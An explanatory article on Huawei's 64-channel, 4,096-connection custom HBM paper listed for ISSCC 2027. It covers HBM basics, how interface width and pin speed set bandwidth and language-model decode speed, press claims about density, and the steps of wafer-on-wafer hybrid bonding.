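# Huawei's 4,096-bit high-bandwidth memory design for ISSCC 2027

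## What Huawei has announced and how high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several layers of silicon stacked on top of each other. The stack sits next to a processor and exchanges data with it over thousands of connections. Large AI processors depend on HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, cites the market researcher Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when SK hynix took about 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. US export restrictions stop all three from supplying HBM to Chinese customers, so Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and the Ascend line of AI processors, designs its own.

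Huawei's newest design became public through a draft programme for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), which the engineering society IEEE holds each February in San Francisco. The programme, dated 23 November 2026, lists a paper whose title begins "A 64-Channel 4096-DQ Custom HBM with Memory Controllers and 5-Layer Wafer ...". A Huawei team in Shenzhen wrote the paper and will present it at 4:00 pm on 16 February 2027, according to a 25 November report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). Bloomberg covered the story on 26 November, and TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) summarised the Bloomberg report a day later.

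Huawei has three other papers at the conference, on a phone processor that uses hybrid bonding and an architecture Huawei calls LogicFolding, a stacked voltage regulator for AI processors, and a clock circuit for fast wired links between chips. The company also designed two earlier types of HBM for its Ascend 950 processors, which it announced in September 2025. 王 writes that it is unclear whether the new design is directly connected to them.

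### From a memory cell to a stack

HBM stores data in layers of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the same technology as a laptop's working memory. A DRAM cell holds one bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects and disconnects like a switch. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read every cell and rewrite its contents many times a second, which engineers call refreshing.

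The cells form a grid. To read from it, the memory opens a whole row, which moves the charges of thousands of cells onto a line of amplifiers, and then selects the columns the processor needs. Opening the row drains the cells, so the amplifiers have to restore them before another row in the same part of the grid can open. The cycle takes some tens of nanoseconds, which is long for a processor whose clock ticks more than once per nanosecond, and decades of work have shortened it only a little. Running many reads at once is much easier than shortening the cycle, and HBM does this on a large scale.

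A separate circuit, the memory controller, works out which row and column hold the data for each of the processor's requests. It orders the requests to reduce unnecessary row openings, issues commands at intervals the DRAM can keep up with, and schedules refreshes. In most systems today, the memory controller is on the processor rather than in the memory.

An HBM stack has a logic chip at the bottom, called the base die, that connects the DRAM to the outside. Its underside has the contacts for the data connections, the lines that carry data into and out of the stack. Engineers abbreviate a data connection as DQ, which is the "DQ" in Huawei's title. The circuits that send and receive signals at each end of these lines are called the physical interface, or PHY. The lines usually run through a thin slab of silicon beneath both the stack and the processor, because an ordinary circuit board can't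 fit thousands of wires so close together. This is also why the stack has to be close to the processor.

The DRAM layers sit above the base die, each a piece of silicon ground thinner than a sheet of paper. Samsung's plans for HBM4E, the faster successor to the current HBM4 standard, include stacks of 8, 12 and 16 layers, according to *삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현…6개월 만에 최고속도 경신* (박, 2026), a report by the Korean outlet iNews24. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the silicon and give the upper layers a short path to the base die. In most of today's HBM, tiny balls of solder called microbumps join these wires between layers. Huawei's design bonds the layers directly, without solder.

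Manufacturers divide a stack's data connections into channels. Each channel has its own commands and its own share of the DRAM, so one channel can open a row while another sends data. HBM4, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, has 2,048 data connections divided into 32 channels of 64.

A read begins when the processor requests the data at some address. The memory controller translates the address into a channel, a layer, a row and a column, and sends a command to open the row. The command passes through the base die and up the TSVs to the right layer, where the row's charges move onto the amplifiers. A second command selects the columns. The data then travel down the TSVs to the base die, out over the channel's 64 connections, and across to the processor. Meanwhile, the other 31 channels of an HBM4 stack can do the same for other addresses.

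More channels allow more of this to happen at once, but their timing also has to match. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains in its account of the ISSCC 2026 papers that signals from different layers arrive with slightly different delays, partly because of small manufacturing differences between the layers and partly because of the TSVs. Taller stacks and the rise from 16 channels to 32 made these mismatches larger. To address them, Samsung gave its HBM4 a calibration circuit that measures the delays channel by channel after the memory powers up. Huawei's design would double the number of channels again, to 64, but its five-layer stack is short by current standards, which should help.

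### Why AI processors wait for memory

A stack's bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second. It depends on how many data connections the stack has (the interface width) and how many bits each connection carries per second (the pin speed). AI processors have become so fast at arithmetic that bandwidth often limits them, because data doesn't reach them quickly enough. 王 calls this problem the "memory wall", which is the industry's name for it.

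How much this matters depends on what the processor is doing. A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are stored in the HBM while the model runs. The model runs in two phases with quite different demands.

In the first phase, prefill, the processor reads the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can work on all its tokens (words or pieces of words) together. It uses each weight that arrives from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. It therefore does a lot of arithmetic for every byte, and its computing speed limits how fast prefill runs.

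In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the processor cannot work on the tokens of one answer together. It has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token, and does very little with each weight before it moves on. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, and a processor whose memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, the figure Huawei gave for the faster of its two Ascend 950 memories. One pass through the weights takes

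70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 0.0175 seconds,

and a single user cannot get more than about 57 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. With twice the bandwidth the ceiling would be about 114.

In practice, operators serve many users at once, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them, and many models use only part of their weights for any one token. Both reduce the memory traffic per token. But the processor also keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of a conversation and generally has to read them separately for every user, so long conversations increase the traffic again.

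王 writes that Huawei intends the cheaper of the Ascend 950's two memory types, HiBL 1.0, for prefill and recommendation systems, and the faster one, HiZQ 2.0, for decode and training. It is unclear which kind of work the new design is for. A very wide interface would be most useful for decode or training, but the width could also make up for slow connections, in which case the total bandwidth might be ordinary.

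### The title, term by term

Until the presentation, the paper's title is almost the whole of the technical record. It breaks down like this:

- "64-Channel" means 64 groups of data connections that work independently, against 32 in HBM4.
- "4096-DQ" is the interface width, 4,096 data connections against HBM4's 2,048, which again comes to 64 per channel if Huawei has divided them evenly.
- "Custom HBM" is HBM whose logic a company designs for a particular customer or processor, with freedom to depart from the standard.
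- "With Memory Controllers" most naturally means that the controllers are inside the stack and no longer on the processor.
- "5-Layer" is the number of silicon layers, though how many of the five store data is not clear from the wording.
- "Wafer-on-Wafer" means that the manufacturer joins whole wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at a time, and cuts them into separate stacks afterwards.
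- "Hybrid Bonding" is the method of joining, copper directly to copper and insulator to insulator.

Custom HBM can take several forms. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Samsung presented plans to move more logic and customer-specific functions into the base die, according to Wang (2026) in the DIGITIMES report *Samsung pushes HBM toward logic, SK Hynix targets packaging at Hot Chips*. Huawei is its own customer because it designs both the memory and the Ascend processors. In *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 李 (2026) says custom HBM is attractive because a company that controls both can design them together and shape the memory interface around what one processor needs. 李 adds that Huawei has not disclosed its controller configuration, layer structure or performance.

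Huawei has also not published the pin speed, which is needed to calculate the bandwidth, or the capacity, which is needed to work out how large a model would fit. It has not disclosed the stack's area, power consumption or manufacturer, nor any product that would use the memory or a date for it.

Samsung gave more detail about its own paper for the same day. 박 reports that the programme lists it as a 48-gigabyte HBM4E with a pin speed of 17 gigabits per second. Multiplying that speed by the standard's 2,048 connections gives the stack's expected bandwidth. Huawei may have left its speed out because of the conference's rules on titles, so the omission is not good evidence that the speed is poor. ISSCC's 2027 call for papers asks for titles of at most 12 to 14 words, with no more than one or two key metrics or techniques. Huawei's title has 13 words and already includes multiple figures.

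The rules also discourage Huawei from releasing the missing details before February. ISSCC does not accept papers whose key ideas and results are already public, and its *Paper Submission* page extends this to material on any public website up to the first day of the conference. If Huawei published a data sheet with substantial technical detail in December, or explained in a press release how the memory works, it would risk losing its place at the conference. The exceptions include preprints and product announcements without technical details, so Huawei could still name a product or say that none is planned.

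### Twice the connections is not twice the density

Some of the coverage has turned the title into a stronger claim. TechNode, in its summary of the Bloomberg report, writes that the design has "twice the data-pin density" of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. What the title supports is twice the number of data connections. Density is a number divided by an area:

density = data connections ÷ area they occupy.

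Huawei has not published the area its 4,096 connections occupy, so their density is unknown. If they occupy the same area as the 2,048 connections of an HBM4 stack, the density is double. If they take up twice the area, the density is the same, and if they take up half, it is four times as high.

The title mentions hybrid bonding as the way to join the five layers to one another. The connections from the stack to the processor are separate and could be as widely spaced as in any other HBM. The press reading may still be right, because hybrid bonding allows closer spacing than microbumps, as 王 notes, and a designer who wanted 4,096 connections in a small space would have good reason to choose it.

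The claim also becomes less precise as it is repeated. The headline of Sky News Arabia's *ذاكرة صينية بكثافة مضاعفة.. هواوي تستهدف عرش سامسونغ و"إس كي هاينكس* (2026) describes Chinese memory "with doubled density" and doesn't mention the pins. In the memory business, "density" usually means how much data a chip stores, so informed readers could think Huawei has doubled the capacity, for which there is no evidence. *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), from the Japanese site すまほん!!, is more careful. It reports that the design has twice as many connections and channels as the HBM4 standard, and adds that twice the connections could in theory carry twice the data at the same speed per connection. That condition matters because nobody outside Huawei and the conference's reviewers knows whether the speed is the same.

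### What acceptance by the conference implies

ISSCC has put a Huawei research paper on its draft schedule, but Huawei has not launched a product. The listing still means something because ISSCC is selective about what it accepts.

李 writes that the conference requires results from real silicon and rejects papers based only on simulation. ISSCC's official wording for 2027 is a little softer. Its call for papers lists "measured results to support claims" among the features of successful submissions, but the list ends with "where appropriate". It also requests "specific and concrete measured data" in the abstract. Van der Spiegel and Smith (2019), in *Writing a good ISSCC paper*, are blunter. They tell authors not to submit a paper that "gives only simulations and has no silicon implementation and test results", and their checklist includes whether a chip has been fabricated and tested. Their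 slides end with a disclaimer that these are only suggestions. But ISSCC still offers authors a guide of that name for 2027, and it would be odd to make an exception for a memory paper whose whole point is a new way of stacking silicon.

Huawei very probably has a working chip that it had measured by 9 September 2026, when submissions closed. ISSCC lets authors revise their manuscript after acceptance but not change the key performance indicators they reported, so the figures presented in February should be the ones the reviewers saw in the autumn.

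The reviewers were not supposed to know whose work they were reading, because ISSCC requires authors to remove their names and affiliations from manuscripts before submission. The subcommittee rates each paper on innovation, significance and technical quality. This blind review counts in Huawei's favour, since neither its reputation nor its political situation should have played a part. However, the reviewers judge a manuscript of up to five pages of text and two of figures, and do not test the chip as part of the review.

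A working test chip is a long way from volume production. For a paper, a team can build a few stacks and honestly report results from the best of them. A factory has to make thousands of stacks, most of which work, at a cost that customers will pay. 李 lists manufacturing process, yield (the share of parts that work), cost control and customer validation as the steps that remain between a paper and a product. ISSCC doesn't require any of these steps to accept a paper.

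The conference has other routes for chips that are close to market. It reserves a very small number of late slots for production-grade chips in products due to launch in 2027, and ISSCC's *Industry & Demonstration Sessions* page describes separate, invitation-only sessions for notable chip products. Final papers for the late slots were due on 1 December, eight days after the date on the draft programme, so Huawei's paper most likely came in through the regular process. That process does not require a product, though Van der Spiegel and Smith note that a chip already in production can still qualify if earlier publications dealt only with its marketing or its uses. TechNode writes that the Bloomberg report did not establish how close Huawei's memory is to commercial production.

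## How interface width and pin speed set bandwidth

Engineers measure pin speed in gigabits per second (Gb/s) and bandwidth in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte has eight bits, so for any memory stack

bandwidth in GB/s = data connections × pin speed in Gb/s ÷ 8.

The HBM4 standard has 2,048 data connections and allows pin speeds up to 8 Gb/s, according to JEDEC's release on Business Wire. Multiplying the two and dividing by 8 bits per byte gives a maximum bandwidth of 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). A working stack delivers less because it has to refresh its cells and loses a little time whenever it switches between reading and writing.

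The formula gives the bandwidth of one stack, and a large AI processor has several. Mujtaba, in *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory*, reports that Nvidia's Rubin processor has 288 GB of HBM4 and up to 22 TB/s of bandwidth. If Rubin uses eight stacks of 36 GB, each supplies up to 2.75 TB/s, which requires a pin speed of about 10.7 Gb/s. A processor designer can also raise the total by adding stacks, if there is room around the processor.

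### The HBM generations

| Memory | Data connections | Channels | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (2013) | 1,024 | 8 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 (2016) | 1,024 | 8 | 2.0 | 256 |
| HBM2E (2019) | 1,024 | 8 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 (2022) | 1,024 | 16 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E (2023) | 1,024 | 16 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4 standard (2025) | 2,048 | 32 | 8.0 | 2,048 |
| Samsung HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 | 32 | 11.7 | 2,995 |
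| Samsung HBM4E (ISSCC 2027 paper) | 2,048 | 32 | 17.0 | 4,352 |
| Huawei custom HBM (ISSCC 2027 paper) | 4,096 | 64 | unpublished | unknown |

Memory makers kept the width at 1,024 connections for about ten years and got all their extra bandwidth from pin speed, which rose nearly tenfold. Siemens (2026), which sells chip design software, puts typical HBM3E pin speeds at 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s. For HBM4, JEDEC doubled the width to 2,048 connections and set a lower pin speed than HBM3E had already reached. Huawei takes the same approach by doubling the width again, to 4,096.

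The published HBM4 standard specifies 8 Gb/s per pin, up from 6.4 Gb/s in JEDEC's preliminary specification of July 2024. *ISSCC 2026*, SemiAnalysis's account of that year's conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), gives the standard's speed as 6.4 Gb/s and its bandwidth as about 2 TB/s, but 6.4 Gb/s over 2,048 connections is only 1.6 TB/s.

Samsung's products run well above the standard. Its March 2026 press release, which Mujtaba reproduces, lists HBM4 at a steady 11.7 Gb/s and a maximum of 13 Gb/s, which would give 3.3 TB/s at the maximum speed. In May, Samsung began shipping samples of HBM4E at up to 16 Gb/s (Samsung, 2026). Samsung's ISSCC 2027 paper raises this to 17 Gb/s, from which 박 calculates a peak of 4.35 TB/s, assuming the stack has the usual 2,048 connections. Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung for 17 to 18 Gb/s.

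### The speed Huawei would need

Turning the formula round gives the pin speed at which 4,096 connections would match each of these memories:

pin speed in Gb/s = bandwidth in GB/s × 8 ÷ 4,096.

Huawei's 4,096-bit interface is twice as wide as that of HBM4 and HBM4E, so it would need only half the speed per pin to match their bandwidth. That is 4 Gb/s to match the HBM4 standard, about 5.9 Gb/s to match Samsung's HBM4 and 8.5 Gb/s to match Samsung's HBM4E. None of these speeds is fast by current standards, since HBM2E reached 3.6 Gb/s in 2019, HBM3 reached 6.4 Gb/s in 2022, and ordinary HBM3E runs faster than 8.5 Gb/s.

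Huawei's stack would deliver 1.8 TB/s at HBM2E's pin speed, slightly less than the HBM4 standard. It would deliver 3.3 TB/s at HBM3's pin speed and 4.9 TB/s at HBM3E's, and the latter is more than Samsung's newest stack delivers. At Samsung's pin speed of 17 Gb/s, it would reach 8.7 TB/s. The paper's title is compatible with any of these speeds, so the doubled interface width does not establish that bandwidth also doubles.

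### What the bandwidth does for a language model

The ceiling on decode for one request at a time, worked out above for a model with 70 GB of weights, is in general

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ data read per token.

The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 gives the bandwidth of Huawei's two Ascend 950 processors as 4 TB/s and 1.6 TB/s (*华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术*, 2026). A model that reads 100 GB of weights per token can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 tokens per second at 4 TB/s and 16 at 1.6 TB/s.

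Batching, which means serving many users from one pass through the weights, raises the total. If the intermediate results of each user's conversation add 2 GB to what the processor reads, one step takes

(100 GB + 2 GB × users) ÷ bandwidth.

With ten users at 4 TB/s, a step takes 0.03 seconds. Each user gets about 33 tokens per second, somewhat fewer than a single user would get alone, but the processor produces about 333 per second in total. At 1.6 TB/s, the same ten users would get about 13 each, or 133 in total.

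Memory capacity limits the batch size, because the weights and all the conversations have to fit in memory. The faster Ascend has 144 GB, enough for 22 users in this example. With that many users, each step reads the entire memory once, and the processor runs about 28 steps per second, producing about 611 tokens per second in total. Operators can use much larger batches by spreading a model over many processors, but at some point arithmetic becomes the limit and more bandwidth stops helping.

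### What more channels do for scattered reads

If Huawei's channels have 64 connections each, as HBM4's do, Huawei doubled HBM4's interface width by doubling the number of channels. JEDEC did the same when it moved from HBM3E's 16 channels to HBM4's 32.

Sixty-four channels would divide evenly over four DRAM layers, 16 to a layer, but not over five. This fits a stack with four memory layers and one logic layer, but it is weak evidence because a designer can spread channels over layers in other ways.

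Each channel's memory is divided into several banks. Each bank has its own grid of cells and its own amplifiers, and can hold one row open at a time. An early version of JEDEC's HBM standard gave each channel 8 or 16 banks, with rows of 2 or 4 kilobytes. Opening a row is efficient when the processor needs all of it, but a processor that needs only 64 bytes must wait while the bank opens thousands, and then uses a few per cent of them.

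Imagine a stream of 64-byte reads at random addresses, so that nearly every read needs a new row. As round numbers, take 16 banks per channel and 50 nanoseconds before a bank can open its next row. The channel can then deliver at most

16 × 64 bytes ÷ 50 ns = 20.5 GB/s.

At 8 Gb/s, a channel's 64 connections could carry 64 GB/s, so they are idle about two thirds of the time. With the same cells running at the same speed, a stack with 32 such channels would deliver about 655 GB/s, and one with 64 would deliver about 1,311 GB/s. Faster pins would not increase bandwidth for this workload because the banks already limit it.

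The gain depends on whether Huawei gave the additional channels their own banks. If it divided the same number of banks among twice as many channels, each channel would have half as many, and scattered reads would gain much less.

Language models benefit less from this than some other programs do. Software can store their weights in long runs, so the processor uses most of each row it opens. Recommendation systems, which look up small entries scattered across very large tables, come closer to the random stream. More channels also require more hardware, because each one needs its own command wires and control circuit. A stack with 64 channels has twice as many of both as HBM4.

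### The arrays behind the interface

An interface can't send data faster than the DRAM supplies it. The cells are slow compared with the pins, so the DRAM reads many bits at once and sends them over each connection one after another. Suppose one read command fetches eight bits for each of a channel's 64 connections. The cells deliver 512 bits together, and at 8 Gb/s per connection the interface sends them in one nanosecond. To keep the connections busy, the channel needs another 512 bits a nanosecond later, usually from a different bank, because a bank can't repeat a read that quickly.

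At 4 Gb/s, the channel has two nanoseconds to transfer the same 512 bits. A 4,096-connection stack would have 64 channels working at half the pace, and the total would still be 2 TB/s. A wider interface therefore gives each channel more time but doesn't reduce how much data the DRAM layers have to produce. If Huawei had added 2,048 connections to DRAM that was already delivering all it could, the bandwidth would not have changed.

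The data also have to travel down through the stack, and Samsung's HBM4 shows how much work a fast pin takes. Ahmad and colleagues write that Samsung made the DRAM on its newest process and the base die on a 4-nanometre logic process. The newer DRAM process makes the memory cells smaller, which left room for four times as many TSVs as before. Channel-by-channel timing calibration alone raised the pin speed from 7.8 to 9.4 Gb/s. All this was expensive, because only about half of the new DRAM process's output worked in 2025 and Samsung's base die costs more than those of SK hynix and Micron.

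### Wide and slow against narrow and fast

JEDEC has itself gone in the opposite direction from Huawei in one case. In July 2026 it released SPHBM4, a version of HBM4 with only 512 connections to the outside, as Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, reports. The DRAM is the same as in HBM4. The base die combines the data of four connections into one that runs four times as fast, according to an earlier Tom's Hardware article on the standard. There are thus at least three ways to reach 2 TB/s, the last of them hypothetical:

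| Design | Data connections | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Time for one bit (picoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPHBM4 | 512 | 32 | 31 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 125 |
| Huawei's width at half HBM4's speed | 4,096 | 4 | 250 |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. In the time for one bit, the voltage on the line has to change and settle, and the receiver has to decide whether it is high or low. Reflections from the ends of the line, interference from neighbouring lines and small clock errors use up part of that time. They matter much less when a bit lasts 250 picoseconds than when it lasts 31. At 17 Gb/s a bit lasts 59 picoseconds, and Samsung's HBM4E includes circuits that check signal quality and detect brief drops in the supply voltage, 박 writes. Samsung uses them to test the chips while still on the wafer.

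The power an interface uses is its energy per bit times the number of bits it carries per second, so two designs with equal bandwidth and equal energy per bit use equal power, whatever their width. Slower lines use less energy per bit because they can have simpler circuits and often a lower voltage. For example, the early HBM standard left out the resistors that draw current to absorb reflections at the ends of faster lines. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so when Samsung cut the voltage of its data connections from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 in HBM4, that part of the energy should have fallen by a little over half.

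Graphics memory has for years used narrow interfaces with fast pins. A comparison published by Wccftech lists an average of 7.5 picojoules per bit for GDDR6, whose chips have 32 data connections running at 14 to 16 Gb/s. At 4.35 TB/s, the bandwidth of Samsung's HBM4E, this would be about 260 watts. That figure covers the whole memory chip and signals that cross a circuit board, so it is a poor guide to fast pins over the short distances inside an AI processor's package, which can be quite efficient. *Memory*, an index of ISSCC papers, lists a 2026 design by He, Luo, Wang and colleagues that sends and receives at 16 Gb/s for 0.51 picojoules per bit. At the same 4.35 TB/s, its interface circuits would use about 18 watts.

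Doubling the interface width at the same pin speed doubles the bandwidth. It also doubles the interface's power unless the energy per bit comes down. In its HBM4 announcement on Design & Reuse, Samsung described power and heat problems from doubling the connections to 2,048.

The main drawback of a wider interface is that it needs more wires and silicon area. Every data connection needs a circuit at both ends and a line between them, and the interface also needs clock and command lines. According to the Tom's Hardware article on SPHBM4, wide interfaces take up so much of a processor's silicon that they limit how many stacks it can have. With 512 connections, the package can use a cheaper organic material instead of the silicon slab under the stack and the processor. Space inside the stack is also tight. Another Tom's Hardware article describes routing HBM4's 2,048 connections as close to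 impossible on a base die made with DRAM technology, which is one reason memory makers turned to logic chip factories.

If the 4,096 connections leave the stack, Huawei would face all of this with twice as many lines. 王 likewise notes that more connections require denser wiring, better packaging and tighter control of power. Higher speed also takes up area, but more of that area is in the memory. According to Ahmad and colleagues, GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, has about 70% of the storage density of comparable laptop and phone memory because its fast-access circuits take up so much of the chip.

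### Why Huawei might prefer width

Huawei has not explained its choice, but one plausible reason is that a wider interface can work with a less advanced DRAM process. Samsung needed its newest DRAM and an advanced base die to get well beyond 10 Gb/s per pin. With 4,096 connections, a company without access to either could match the bandwidth of Samsung's HBM4 at about HBM3's pin speed, provided that it could build enough banks and vertical wiring. The main difficulty would then be bonding the layers rather than making fast circuits, and Huawei may think it has a better chance of solving that.

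There is some evidence against this. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker, will present a memory interface at 17.6 Gb/s and a DDR5 chip at 9.2 Gb/s per pin at the same conference, 李 reports. Even the DDR5 speed is higher than the 8.5 Gb/s Huawei would need to match Samsung's HBM4E. A DDR5 chip has few data connections, and running thousands at that speed in a hot stack is harder, but Chinese engineers can evidently design fast pins. Huawei might have chosen width because it saves energy, or because hybrid bonding made the extra connections easy to add.

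### When the industry expects 4,096 connections

Huawei's competitors will probably reach the same width. The most detailed public forecast is a 371-page roadmap from TERALAB, a laboratory at the Korean university KAIST (introduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Roadmap*, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed*, the laboratory expects HBM5 in 2029, with 4,096 connections running at the HBM4 standard's 8 Gb/s, for 4 TB/s per stack. HBM6 would follow in 2032 with the same width but twice the speed, for 8 TB/s. HBM7 would double the width to 8,192 connections, according to 3D InCites (2025). These are researchers' projections, and no memory maker has committed to them.

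Will Chu, a senior vice president at the chip designer Marvell, also expects HBM5 to have 4,096 connections. Samsung has not confirmed the width. At an event in Taiwan in September 2026, its memory planning chief, Choi Jang-seok, set the goal of doubling HBM4E's performance and improving performance per watt by 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* infers a 4,096-bit interface from this, on the grounds that doubling the pin speed in one generation is barely realistic. Its estimate of about 4 TB/s per stack in 2028 or 2029 looks low, since Samsung's HBM4E already exceeds that.

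Samsung also plans to make HBM5's base die on a 2-nanometre process for a speed gain of over 50%, according to *Samsung's next AI memory chip leverages its 2nm process* (Farooqui, 2026). If this means pin speed compared with HBM4E's 17 Gb/s, a 50% gain would give 25.5 Gb/s per pin and about 6.5 TB/s over 2,048 connections. Doubling HBM4E's bandwidth to 8.7 TB/s would take either 34 Gb/s per pin over 2,048 connections or 17 Gb/s over 4,096. Widening the interface is the easier option, but Samsung could still choose another approach. TrendForce (2026) cites Korean reports that put mass production of HBM5 around 2028.

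Huawei would thus present a 4,096-connection memory one or two years before the industry expects to sell one. Part of that lead comes from comparing a research chip with products, and Huawei doesn't have to wait for JEDEC to agree on a standard. Huawei's design also joins the layers differently from KAIST's forecast, in which HBM5 reaches 4,096 connections with ordinary microbumps and direct copper bonding arrives only with HBM6.

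## How wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding joins the layers

Hybrid bonding makes two kinds of joint in one process. The surface of each wafer is mostly insulator, usually a form of silicon oxide, with small copper pads set into it. When two such surfaces meet, their insulators stick to each other and hold the wafers together. Heating then fuses each copper pad with the one opposite, connecting the wafers electrically.

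Damnang (2026), in *Hybrid Bonding, Fully Dissected*, dates the first commercial product to 2016, when Sony used hybrid bonding in a phone's image sensor. That sensor had two layers, so it needed only one bond. Five layers need four bonds, and each one after the first adds a new wafer to a stack that has already been through bonding. Huawei has not described its bonding process, but published accounts of wafer bonding agree on the main steps.

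### From polished wafers to finished stacks

The factory etches holes into the insulator, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess with a mixture of chemicals and abrasive. The polished insulator's roughness has to be below 0.5 nanometres, about the width of two atoms, according to John Lau of the Taiwanese substrate maker Unimicron in the trade magazine Chip Scale Review (2026). The copper has to end up slightly lower than the insulator. In the same issue, Tobias Wernicke and Bernd Dielacher of EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonding machines, put the usual recess at 2 to 4 nanometres and write that the factory has to control it to less than a nanometre across the whole wafer.

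The recess leaves room for the copper to expand later. Copper grows by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, and the insulator hardly grows at all. If a pad is 1 micrometre (1,000 nanometres) deep, heating it from 20 to 300°C raises its surface by roughly

1,000 nm × 0.000017 × 280 = 4.8 nm.

When heated, the copper expands, closing a 3-nanometre recess and pressing the two pads together. It rises somewhat more than it would by expanding freely, because the insulator confines it at the sides and forces it upwards. If polishing removes far too much copper, the pads never touch and the connection stays open; if it removes too little, the copper sticks out and keeps the insulators apart. Engineers call an overly deep hollow "dishing", one of two problems named in the headline of Chiang (2026), *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*.

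Next, the factory cleans the wafers and treats them with plasma, an electrically charged gas that adds chemical groups of oxygen and hydrogen to the insulator. These groups help the surfaces stick at room temperature and reduce the heat needed afterwards. Dirt is the main danger at this step. A particle smaller than a micrometre holds the surfaces apart and leaves a gap across many pads, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). A round gap 100 micrometres wide would break about 80 connections if they were 10 micrometres apart, and about 7,900 if they were 1 micrometre apart.

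The bonding machine then finds alignment marks on both wafers and lines them up. It can correct a sideways shift or a rotation by moving one wafer, but a difference in size is harder to correct. The edge of a 300-millimetre wafer is 150 millimetres from the centre, so if one wafer is larger by a millionth, the pads at the edge are misaligned by 0.15 micrometres. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths per degree, so a one-degree temperature difference between the wafers would produce an error of 0.39 micrometres at the edge. Samsung's engineers calculate that connections 2 micrometres apart tolerate less than 0.4 micrometres of misalignment if half the pad area is to overlap (Lee, Suk and colleagues, in *An Innovative Approach for Advanced Packaging in 3D System Integration*). By the same proportion, connections 10 micrometres apart would tolerate about 2 micrometres.

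To start the bond, a pin pushes down the centre of the upper wafer until it touches the lower one. The contact then spreads outwards by itself as the surfaces attract each other, and the alignment can't be changed once they have met. The pin also stretches the upper wafer a little, so manufacturers may curve the lower wafer to match. Wernicke and Dielacher add that on a wafer with copper patterns, the contact has to spread around the metal, which distorts the wafer unevenly in a way that no shift or rotation can correct.

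At this stage the bond is strong enough for handling but not permanent. The factory then heats the wafers, commonly to around 300°C, and the chemical groups on the two insulators react to form permanent bonds. The copper expands, and atoms move across the boundary until each pair of pads is one piece of metal. The insulator seals the copper off from the air, so the copper doesn't oxidise. Some combinations of logic and memory can't withstand this much heat. Wernicke and Dielacher put the limit below 200°C in some cases, and suggest copper with finer grains, which fuses at lower temperatures. If Huawei heats its stack after every bond, the first two layers are heated four times.

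The bonded pair is about 1.5 millimetres thick, and the TSVs of the upper wafer are still buried. The factory grinds the back of that wafer down to expose the ends of the TSVs. DRAM layers in HBM are 30 to 50 micrometres thick, so the grinding removes more than 90% of the wafer's thickness. Silicon this thin warps and cracks easily, although the lower wafer supports it. Any unevenness left by the grinding makes the next bond harder. The factory deposits new insulator and copper pads on the exposed back, polishes them, and repeats the process with the next wafer.

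In wafer-on-wafer bonding, the wafers are cut into separate stacks only after the last bond. Sawing produces particles, which Lee and colleagues name as a direct cause of voids in hybrid bonding, but by then the joints are already sealed.

### How pitch sets the number of connections

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one connection to the centre of the next. On a square grid, each connection takes up an area of one pitch by one pitch, so

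connections per square millimetre = 1 ÷ (pitch in millimetres)².

At 40 micrometres this is 1 ÷ 0.04² = 625. Cutting the pitch to a quarter gives 16 times as many.

| Pitch (µm) | Connections per mm² | Area for 4,096 connections (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 625 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 27,778 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

An HBM chip has an area of very roughly 100 square millimetres, so 4,096 connections would fit even at a pitch of 40 micrometres. That pitch allows 625 connections per square millimetre, so HBM4's 2,048 would take up only 3.3 square millimetres, although Damnang writes that it is too coarse for them. A real stack needs many more vertical connections than its data width suggests, because it also has to carry power and commands, and may use several slow wires inside the stack for each fast one outside. Each TSV also takes up silicon that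 could have held memory cells. A finer pitch reduces the area that all these connections take up, but the interface width alone doesn't prove that Huawei needed one.

Huawei's TSVs may limit the density of connections before its copper pads do, because data from the top of a five-layer stack has to pass through the silicon of the layers below. Tom's Hardware reports figures from TSMC's 2026 technology symposium of about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for two chips bonded face to face, and about 1,500 when the signals go through TSVs. The lower density corresponds to a grid of about 26 micrometres.

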